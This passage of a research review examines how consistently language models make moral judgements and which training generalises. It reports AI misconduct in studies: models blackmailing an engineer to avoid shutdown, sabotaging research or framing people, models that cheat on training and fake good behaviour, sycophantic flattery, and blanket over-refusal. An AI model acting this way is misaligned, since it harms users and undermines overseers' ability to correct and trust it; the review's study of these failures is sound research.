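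Premise 5 is therefore plausible but only partly tested. Language models learn moral categories and a general ability to evaluate from predicting text, which is more than the proposal could have assumed a few years ago. The studies so far used open models much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, which may combine facts in ways the tested models do not. If facts about rights or consent can be read from a model's internal representations but do not affect its verdicts, Xie and Alanwar's repair of the predictor suggests that training could fix this. Developers would need to look inside the model to confirm that the training had worked.

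## How models' moral judgements hold up when cases change

Researchers can look inside only models with public weights, but they can test any model by changing a case and checking whether its verdict changes. The verdict on handing the key to the man at the locked door should change if he turns out to be a burglar, but not if he arrives on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. According to premise 6, an AI with a structured moral model judges new cases better than one without. The simplest new cases to try are slightly altered versions of a familiar one.

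A good test needs both morally relevant and morally irrelevant changes. A model that approves of everything will pass a test with only irrelevant changes, and a model that answers at random will sometimes appear to respond to relevant ones.

### A roadmap for testing moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues argue that existing tests measure moral performance but provide little evidence about moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of one co-author's university, describes three problems the researchers want new tests to overcome.

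One problem is imitation. Language models have read the standard moral test questions and much commentary on them, so they may answer well from memory. Haas and colleagues therefore want cases that no model has seen, written to mislead a model that judges by resemblance. In their example, described in Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The story superficially resembles incest but raises different moral issues. Stanford's class notes, *Moral evaluations*, turn the idea into two cases, one in which the father helps his infertile son by deceit and one in which he does so through a clinic, with consent.

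Another problem is that many considerations bear on a moral case, and their weight depends on context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want testers to vary both relevant and irrelevant details in each question. They also want testers to vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short written reply.

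The remaining problem is that norms differ between cultures, so a test with a single answer key would count some reasonable disagreements as mistakes. Haas and colleagues do not think clever test design can solve this, and suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. Tests that change a case partly avoid the problem because they compare a model's judgements before and after the change. Somebody still has to decide which changes are relevant, but that is often much easier than judging the case itself.

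In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on evaluating moral competence and objected that existing tests mostly check whether models agree with human judgements.

### When only irrelevant details change

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short, unrelated story in front of moral questions. The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

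Some of the questions had a clearly right answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. On these questions, unpleasant stories reduced the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action by 30 percentage points on average, the largest drop of any model. At least 20 of those points came from adding a story, whatever its tone, because unpleasant stories did at most 9 points worse than neutral ones in any of the models. A small model may lose track of the task when its prompt gets longer.

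In another experiment, Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong after an unpleasant story than with no story, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one. On real dilemmas, where each option breaks some moral rule, stories shifted the models' choices by an average of 10 to 21 points, depending on the model.

Irrelevant details can influence people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, though critics dispute how much these experiments show. If human moral judgement rests on a structured model, the model evidently does not always keep irrelevant details from affecting that judgement.

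A change of language is a harder case. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave models 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese. To find out why such reversals happen, the researchers separately varied the language of the story and the language in which nine models wrote out their reasoning.

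Changing the language a model reasoned in mattered about twice as much as changing the language of the story. On the Reddit dilemmas, it shifted the share of people a model condemned by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the story language. Individual verdicts changed more often than these averages suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Each model changed between 16 and 37 per cent of its verdicts on whichever collection it handled less consistently.

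To see what had changed, Li and colleagues fitted an equation to each model's verdicts:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d x_d$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model condemns the person, $x_d$ is how strongly the story raises a moral concern such as harm or loyalty, $\beta_d$ is the weight the model gives that concern, and $\beta_0$ is its general severity. The order of the weights stayed much the same across languages (a rank correlation of 0.88), but the severity changed. If the weighted concerns in a story add up to 0.3 and $\beta_0$ is 0 in English, the model condemns the person with probability 0.57. If $\beta_0$ falls to −0.6 in Chinese and the weights stay the same, the probability falls to 0.43 and the verdict reverses.

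This is encouraging for the proposal, because it suggests that models apply similar priorities in both languages but set different thresholds for judging something wrong. The evidence has two weaknesses. Language models produced the ratings of each story's moral concerns. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English, so some of the extra leniency may come from less thought. Language may also be somewhat relevant to the judgements, because the instructions told the model to think like a native Chinese speaker, which could imply that it should use local standards. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it.

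Social pressure should also carry little weight when it comes without reasons. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured an answer. The models changed their answers to factual questions more readily when the pressure was towards the correct answer, but on moral questions they gave in about equally whether the pressure was towards the correct answer or away from it. However, their moral answers were no better than chance even before any pressure (50.3 per cent). If a model's answers are unrelated to the answer key, pressure towards the key and pressure away from it should work equally well, so the result is weak evidence about moral judgement in particular.

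### When the facts that matter change

A judge who ignored everything about a case would pass all the tests so far, so tests must also change something important. In 2024, Fränken and colleagues generated dilemmas from causal templates. A template specifies, for example, whether a harm is a means or a side effect and whether it was avoidable, and a language model then writes a story for each version. Like people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged harm in these new stories less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect, and less permissible when it was avoidable. Mikhail's act trees contain the same distinctions.

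Schröder and colleagues obtained a less favourable result in 2025. When they slightly reworded moral test items in ways that greatly changed or even reversed the meaning, the models' ratings differed notably from people's. A model that recognised a familiar item and overlooked the change would give such ratings. The two results are compatible, because a story produced from a causal template contains many signs of what has changed, whereas a small rewording leaves only one.

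Another test of moral judgement is whether a model notices when a rule does not deserve obedience. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a July 2026 survey of his laboratory's work, describes an experiment in which users asked models for help getting around a rule. In some cases, the rule was unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose it, and helping would harm nobody. In others, refusing would have been right.

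OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok helped with most requests, including many it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better, though they also defended rules that deserved no compliance. Lazar blames the training that models receive after they have learned to predict text, and suspects that OpenAI's written specification contributes. A model that defends every rule is consistent but ignores the purpose of the rules, like a hotel clerk who will not give out a key even when a guest has collapsed.

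### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) changed relevant features in small steps. They took statements that earlier researchers had used to measure what language models value and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a "ladder". In a ladder about wildlife, for instance, the weakest version might give an endangered species slight protection and the strongest a full recovery. They checked the ladders for ambiguity and kept 100.

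They then asked models to choose between each rung and an unrelated statement. If a model prefers a species' full recovery to a partial one, and the partial recovery to a new concert hall, it should also prefer the full recovery to the concert hall, because otherwise its preferences are circular.

Each model made every choice 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half of them. This gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each rung. A curve passes if it never falls, as in this example from Ajayi and colleagues:

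$$0.10,\ 0.20,\ 0.35,\ 0.50,\ 0.65,\ 0.75,\ 0.90$$

If the fifth number were 0.48, the curve would fail, because the model would choose the fifth rung slightly less often than the fourth. The 100 ladders and 30 comparison statements give 3,000 curves per model. The table shows six of the 16 configurations tested. Its last column gives the share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend.

| Model | Compares two rungs correctly | Curves that never fall | Curves that clearly rise |
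| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98% | 80% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99% | 74% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99% | 41% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 96% | 25% | 86% |

All these models pick the better of two rungs when they see them together, but they often fail to keep that order when they compare each rung with something else. The average pass rate across the 16 configurations was 59.5 per cent, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

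The measure is strict, however, because a curve has six steps and one small dip is enough to fail it. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that only about one step in twelve went down. The measure is also lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always picks the concert hall, however well the species does, would get a perfect score. This may explain why Claude Opus 4.6, whose average curve is notably flat, has the best pass rate in the table but the fewest curves that clearly rise.

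Pass rates varied widely by subject. With reasoning switched on, an average of 89 per cent of curves passed for statements about life and species, compared with 43 per cent for religion and 39 per cent for personal freedom. Reasoning raised the pass rates of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80 to 71 per cent. Larger models were not reliably more coherent.

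Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are less coherent about religion and freedom because the people who wrote their training text disagree about these subjects. Lazar hypothesises instead that when developers train a model to take on a particular character, the character may have steady values only on subjects close to those in its training. On unfamiliar subjects, the model may fall back on the jumble of viewpoints it had before. One model tested before this kind of training passed on only 10 per cent of curves, which fits the hypothesis. But Ajayi and colleagues calculated this model's win rates from the probabilities it gave to each answer, and such precise numbers make tiny dips more likely to show up, so its result is not directly comparable with those of the other models. Lazar's laboratory had not yet tested the hypothesis when he wrote.

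### Relevant and irrelevant changes together

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, combined both kinds of change in one experiment. They set out four conditions that any coherent way of deciding should meet, whatever its moral content:

- Stability: rewording a case does not change the verdict.
- Monotonicity: as one relevant quantity rises, such as the amount of harm, the verdict may change in one direction but not swing back and forth.
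- Decisiveness: repeated runs of the same case give mostly the same verdict.
- Pareto viability: when everyone affected prefers the same option and every authority permits it, the model chooses it.

The monotonicity condition uses the verdict rate, which is the share of runs in which the model takes a certain action. Write $\bar p_j$ for the rate at level $j$ of five. The total movement $T$ and the net movement $N$ are

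$$T = \sum_{j=1}^{4} |\bar p_{j+1} - \bar p_j|, \qquad N = |\bar p_5 - \bar p_1|$$

and the score is roughly $N/T$. If the rates only ever move in one direction, $N$ equals $T$ and the score is 1.

Suppose an AI agent controls a hotel's doors, and a visitor asks it to open a guest's room because the guest seems ill. The guest's condition ranges from a headache at level 1 to not breathing at level 5. The table gives invented rates at which four agents open the door at each level. The last column is decisiveness, which is 1 when every rate is 0 or 1, and 0 when every rate is one half.

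| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | $N$ | $T$ | Monotonicity | Decisiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens from level 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradual | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Erratic | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Never opens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

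The erratic agent opens the door more often for the sickest guest than for the one with a headache, but three quarters of the movement in its rate cancels out as the rate rises and falls. Libert and colleagues also correct for chance variation, which would raise the agent's score only to 0.26 with 500 runs at each level. The agent that never opens the door gets a perfect score, because the formula counts a constant rate as monotonic. Only Pareto viability can detect this agent's failure, because it adds the information that the guest, the visitor and the hotel manager all want the door open.

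Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three situations. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's agent can answer a question about privacy directly or, as the company prefers, link to its policy. Each situation had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and each model judged every combination 100 times. The overall score for a situation combines all four conditions and has a maximum of 1.

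| Model | Chemical leak | Privacy question | Sale to elderly customer | Largest gap between wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 points |
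| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

The last column is the strongest evidence against the idea that these models have a stable moral model. It shows the largest difference in verdict rate between wordings of a case at any one level of stakes. Rewording alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by 99 points, which means it almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another. These are worst cases, and the researchers chose dilemmas in which either option is defensible, so some uncertainty is reasonable. But a model that was evenly split between the options should choose each about half the time under every wording.

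Models responded much better to changes in the stakes. Monotonicity was below 0.9 in only five of the 27 combinations of model and situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the expensive plan 96 per cent of the time when it cost the customer an insignificant amount, and 2 per cent of the time when it would take half her pension. Several models, however, scored well on the chemical leak without showing such sensitivity, because they deferred to the engineer however bad the spill became.

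The Pareto viability cases revealed a different kind of error. When the company's lawyers said that the internal documents contained mistakes and the customer preferred to read the policy online, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still sometimes chose to answer the privacy question directly. GPT-5.4 made no errors on such cases in this situation, though it was unreliable when the right choice was open to debate.

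Libert and colleagues conclude that language-model agents may not yet be the kind of thing that can be aligned with anyone's values. Three scripted situations are too few to support such a broad conclusion, and the monotonicity results count against it. The study does show that testing one wording of a case is not enough to tell how an agent will behave. Libert and colleagues also warn that training models to score well might produce rigid rule-followers.

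### Single cases in which models do well

Models have done best in tests of what they notice in a case and how they reason about it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked models and people to list the morally relevant features of twelve short cases, connect those features with reasons and argue for a conclusion. Lazar, one of the researchers, reports that judges who did not know who wrote each answer rated the models' answers at least as highly as the people's. The models did worse relative to people when the team added a lot of irrelevant detail to the cases.

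Lazar's group later ran a bigger test with 1,000 generated cases. The researchers asked models to list the relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding irrelevant text, a long chat transcript or distractors from Shaw and colleagues' work. The two lists largely agreed, although the additions badly disrupted the answers of a very small model with half a billion parameters. So the kind of distractor that changes a model's verdict may leave its list of relevant features mostly unchanged. Lazar admits that the test may be too easy, and points out that anyone who has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters.

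*MoReBench* (2025), a larger benchmark by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, tests the quality of moral reasoning. It contains 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. A criterion might require an answer to mention a certain person's interests or to explain how two considerations interact. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly spoil an answer, to +3, for something essential. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total gives a score.

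Strong models score about 60 to 75 out of 100, which Chiu and colleagues take as a sign that moral reasoning is lacking. But when two groups of experts wrote their best analyses of 30 of the cases in about 500 words each, arguing for opposite conclusions, they averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The similarity of these scores suggests that the criteria do not favour one conclusion, and the low averages suggest that a good short analysis will miss many of the criteria.

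In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) thought the models had been given a different task from the philosophers, who wrote the criteria, so they asked models to write criteria too. On 100 cases, the criteria from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers' criteria contained. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After they had two language models rewrite these narrower criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

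This makes a low score on the original benchmark much weaker evidence of poor reasoning, but it does not show that the models reason well. Four small models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, also produced 81 to 86 per cent of the experts' points. After the rewriting, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. A test that gives these two models such similar scores probably measures something that even weak models do well, such as listing the considerations that usually come up. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method cannot check whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning behind it.

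### Why the results seem to conflict

Differences between models explain part of the conflict. Distractors had the largest effects on small models, while Lazar's more favourable conclusions are mainly about advanced ones. None of the studies covers the strongest systems of late 2026, whose judgements may be more consistent. Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that benchmarks define moral competence differently, which leads to different conclusions.

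But the conflict remains when the model is the same. GPT-5.4 took part in three of the studies, with these results:

| What GPT-5.4 had to do | Study | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write down the points in philosophers' criteria | Zhu and Lazar | 88% of them |
| Say which of two rungs on a ladder is better | Ajayi and colleagues | 99% correct |
| Keep the rungs in order against an unrelated statement | Ajayi and colleagues | 59% of curves, with reasoning |
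| Give the same verdict when the wording changes | Libert and colleagues | Rates up to 97 points apart |

Llama 3.2 3B shows the same contrast. It produced 81 per cent of the experts' points, but an unpleasant story about nothing in particular made it 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right action in a clear case.

These results make sense if recognising relevant features, reasoning about one case and keeping verdicts coherent across cases are different abilities. Lazar calls the first two local competence and the third part of global competence. A model can list everything that matters about the man at the door and argue well for its verdict, but reach the opposite verdict when the same facts are reworded. Lazar believes that models have largely mastered local competence, at least in written cases, and that coherence is the next challenge. The evidence supports his view of coherence.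 It also supports his view of local competence, but more strongly for recognising features than for weighing them.

### What a structured model should do

If a model reaches its verdicts by working out who wants what, who consents and who is harmed, then rewording a story should affect the verdict only when it changes the model's reading of those facts. Mistakes should therefore come in groups. A model that misreads who lives in the house should misjudge what to do about the key, whether to call the police and whom to apologise to, and correcting that one fact should correct all three verdicts. A story about an unfamiliar subject should cause little trouble as long as its parts are familiar.

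A model that has learned a preference judges an answer by how closely it resembles answers people approved of. It should do well on common subjects and typical wording, and less well on unusual ones. It should also follow a surface feature over a value when the two favour different answers, as models did in the Deep Value Benchmark. It can still respond correctly to a morally relevant change if that change usually comes with recognisable words, so good results on familiar dilemmas are compatible with either a learned preference or a structured model of morality.

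The models tested so far show some of both patterns. Their reactions to means and side effects, their orderly response to rising stakes and their stable priorities across languages fit a structured model. But their verdicts also vary widely with wording, which fits a learned preference better. So does their weaker coherence on some subjects, if Lazar's hypothesis is correct. The simplest reading is that the models represent many of the right considerations but other things also influence their verdicts. Libert and colleagues leave open a more pessimistic reading, in which the models have no underlying policy and their inconsistency is how they decide.

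To tell a misread fact from a bad judgement, a researcher could ask the model after each rewording both whether the man lives in the house and whether to give him the key. If both answers change, the model has misread the story, and its way of judging may be sound. If it still answers that he doesn't live there but would now give him the key, something other than the relevant facts has changed its verdict.

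Even that experiment would not settle whether a structured model of morality improves an AI's moral judgements, because released AI systems differ in size, data and training. To test that, researchers have to change the training while keeping size and data fixed.

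## Which kinds of training carry over to new moral cases

In 2025, Anthropic reported that language models from several companies, including its own Claude models, sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude. In most of the experiments, the model stays the same and only the training changes, as a test of premise 6 requires.

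The researchers' main measure is how often a model takes the harmful option, averaged across three situations in which it can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time. The researchers first tried training the model on cases like the test. They generated similar situations and used about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude had not taken the harmful option. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Choosing the transcripts by the score of Anthropic's reward model worked even less well, apparently because that model was also poor at judging how an AI should behave.

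They then had Claude write new answers to these dilemmas with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to object to unjust rules instead of evading them. They removed the instructions before training. The new answers avoided the harmful option just as the old ones had, but they more often discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on the new answers worked much better than training on the old ones.

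In another training set, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight and asks Claude for advice, and Claude gives a careful answer. Sizes in the table are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Size | Harmful option taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | none | 22% |
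| Cases like the test, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, good actions with moral reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows are almost equal on this test. On an automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, however, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on cases like the test. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases like the test, and Claude Opus 4.5 was not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. These two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

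Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning and also appeared in a lighter version of the audit.

### Structure, character or variety?

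The moral proposal is one possible explanation of these results. If the advice taught Claude which considerations matter, Claude could apply them to its own dilemmas. The best evidence for this comes from the last step in producing the advice, in which Claude compared each draft answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model took the harmful option 19 per cent of the time instead of about 1 per cent.

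The users' dilemmas were the same with and without the rewriting, so a wider variety of situations cannot explain this difference. But rewriting can change an answer's tone and caution as well as its reasons, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

Variety alone helps a little. In another experiment, the researchers kept ordinary harmful requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and more varied background instructions. Reinforcement learning on this mixture improved behaviour on the blackmail-type tests slightly faster than training on the plain requests did.

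The remaining explanation is that Claude learned what sort of character it is. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name, though an AI's name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in situations the safety training did not cover, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs do in the fiction in its training data. If so, stories about well-behaved AIs would help by changing how it predicts an AI will act.

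The blackmail-type tests cannot distinguish a learned structure from a learned character, because the right choice in all of them is to avoid the harmful option. A model that had only become more timid would score as well as one that understood what is wrong with blackmail. Matching cases in which the alarming act is right, such as revealing a secret to stop a crime, would distinguish the two models. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

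### Teaching a model a moral theory

Developers could also give a model moral structure by teaching it a theory. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 work out the right choice in contested dilemmas under each of three theories: utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which judges an action by what it shows about a person's character. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the answer under the other two theories was not to.

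The researchers kept only dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. For each theory, they trained a copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 119 dilemmas and tested it on 50 others. A copy earned 3 points for choosing its theory's action and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to a total of 2 keyword points.

An and Du measured the result with an alignment score,

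$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_g e^{s_g/\tau}}$$

where $s_f$ is how far the model's choices agree with theory $f$, the sum runs over all three theories, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences count. On the unseen dilemmas, utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score by 0.757, from 0.207 to 0.964. Deontological training raised the deontological score by 0.450, to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics failed to improve on the model's starting score of 0.586.

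A modest difference in choices can look like a strong leaning, because these gains are not percentage points of agreement. If $\tau$ were 0.1, a model that agreed with the three theories in 60, 50 and 50 per cent of cases would score 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. An and Du also report each copy's best score at any point in training, measured on the same 50 dilemmas, which favours points where the copy scored well by chance. The deontological copy peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

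The reward is also a weak check on reasoning, because a wrong choice explained in the right vocabulary still earns a point and nothing tests whether the reasoning supports the choice. An and Du did not train a copy of the model on the choices alone, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning within a theory helped the training carry over to new cases.

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to pass moral reasoning from large models to a small one. They first tested different prompts on 12 open models and four sets of moral questions. Asking for reasoning of any kind raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points over asking for a bare verdict. A prompt built on a list of human values and the ethics of care, which stresses empathy and relationships, raised it by 3.7 points, and a prompt to reason from first principles raised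 it by 7.3. The structured prompts did not help every model. On one set of questions, Olmo-32B's accuracy fell from 75 per cent with bare verdicts to 71 per cent with the prompt about values and care.

Chakraborty and colleagues then had two large models write reasoning and verdicts in these formats, and trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to reproduce them. Its accuracy improved on all three sets of questions, most with first-principles reasoning. But they trained and tested it on questions from the same collections, and they don't report training a copy on the verdicts alone.

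New questions from the same collection as the training questions are an easy test of whether training carries over. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model with only a billion parameters to match how Americans answer opinion surveys. On questions it had not seen, the average distance between its answers and people's fell from about 0.22 to 0.13, almost as low as on its training questions (0.12). The training carried over without involving any moral theory. How well such training carries over to a new topic depends on how closely that topic is related to the training topics.

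*Broadening the training set for alignment* makes the same point about a network that learns to recognise forks. Most tests of new cases are like showing the network a new fork of a familiar design. A harder test would be to show it a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table. For a model trained on moral cases about keys, the equivalent might be a request for someone's password, where there is no door or burglar but it still matters whose account it is.

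### Which values change together

Training a model on a single value can change its behaviour in many other situations. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four base models on one value at a time, then tested each trained model on 11,188 situations in which two values recommend different actions. They did this for 49 of the values with two methods. One method used 4,000 comparisons in which one answer followed the value better, and the other method used sample answers written to follow the value.

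Suppose a model sides with value $v_2$ in a share $a$ of its conflicts, and in a share $a'$ after training on value $v_1$. The effect of that training is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[1ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If training on fairness raised a model's support for honesty from 40 to 70 per cent, $G$ would be 0.5, because that is half of the possible improvement. If support fell instead to 20 per cent, $G$ would be −0.5.

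The researchers then tried to predict $G$ before any training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted it, with a correlation of 0.05. The model's internal activity was a much better predictor. For each value, they measured how this activity differed between answers that followed the value and answers that went against it. Values with similar differences tended to change together, with a correlation of 0.45 for the best methods. The highest possible correlation is about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty.

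So a model's values have some internal organisation, which affects how training on one value changes the others. The proposal needs such organisation, but the organisation a model learns may not be good. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more inclined to flatter users. A sound moral model would distinguish kindness from flattery, because telling a friend that his dangerous plan is fine does not help him. Warm people in the models' training text may tend to agree with others, which could explain why training for warmth also increased flattery.

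Liu and colleagues also trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values. Versions whose six values had more similar internal patterns tended to stick to them better after the researchers added an answer to the conversation that went against those values (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not reliably predict how well a version stuck to them.

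This study used both comparisons and sample answers, so it comes close to testing preference training against an alternative. But the two methods used different data, and the aim was to predict side effects. The study does not show which method works better on unfamiliar cases.

### When narrow training spreads harm

Training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write code with security holes also made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in realistic conditions. Models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also began to fake good behaviour and sabotage safety work.

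Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff produced the effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 and then tried to reverse it (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, 2026). They trained some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Afterwards they retrained each copy on correct answers or secure code. They measured harm by giving the models 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and scoring the responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as possible).

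| Training data | Before | After harmful training | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The figures overstate how badly the models usually behave, because the researchers generated ten answers to every prompt and counted only the worst. The increase is still large, and wrong trivia answers are not obviously immoral. If a model stored its rules about honesty, insults and safety separately, training it on 800 wrong trivia answers should not have changed its rule about insults. The spread is good evidence that such traits are linked inside these models.

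A structured moral model is one way to link careless code with dangerous advice, because someone who stops caring what happens to other people will produce both for the same reason. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that the link is a persona. In their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters as it learns to predict text, and harmful training makes it more likely to imitate a bad one.

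This could happen quickly. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to speaking as a careful assistant and 1 per cent to speaking as a malicious one. The careful assistant answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time and the malicious one 90 per cent. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer raises the probability of the malicious character to 15 per cent, and a second raises it to 77 per cent. The model would then produce insults because malicious characters tend to do so. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect, though it does not carry out this calculation explicitly.

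The retraining results fit the persona explanation better. Training on correct trivia answers, which don't explain why insults are wrong, lowered the harm score from 0.71 to 0.43, and from 0.80 to 0.18 in the largest model. If the harmful training had destroyed moral knowledge, 800 facts about subjects like geography could hardly have restored it. Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil, or as trusted or feared. The average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after harmful training, then fell to 0.19 after the retraining.

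A simpler explanation is that models have a general sense of good and bad, which requires neither a persona nor a moral model. Liga and colleagues found that small models use largely the same components to judge thefts, rude remarks and risky shortcuts, which suggests such a general sense. If so, training that pushes a model towards bad answers of one kind could push it towards bad answers of every kind. This would also explain the reversal, though perhaps not the change in self-description.

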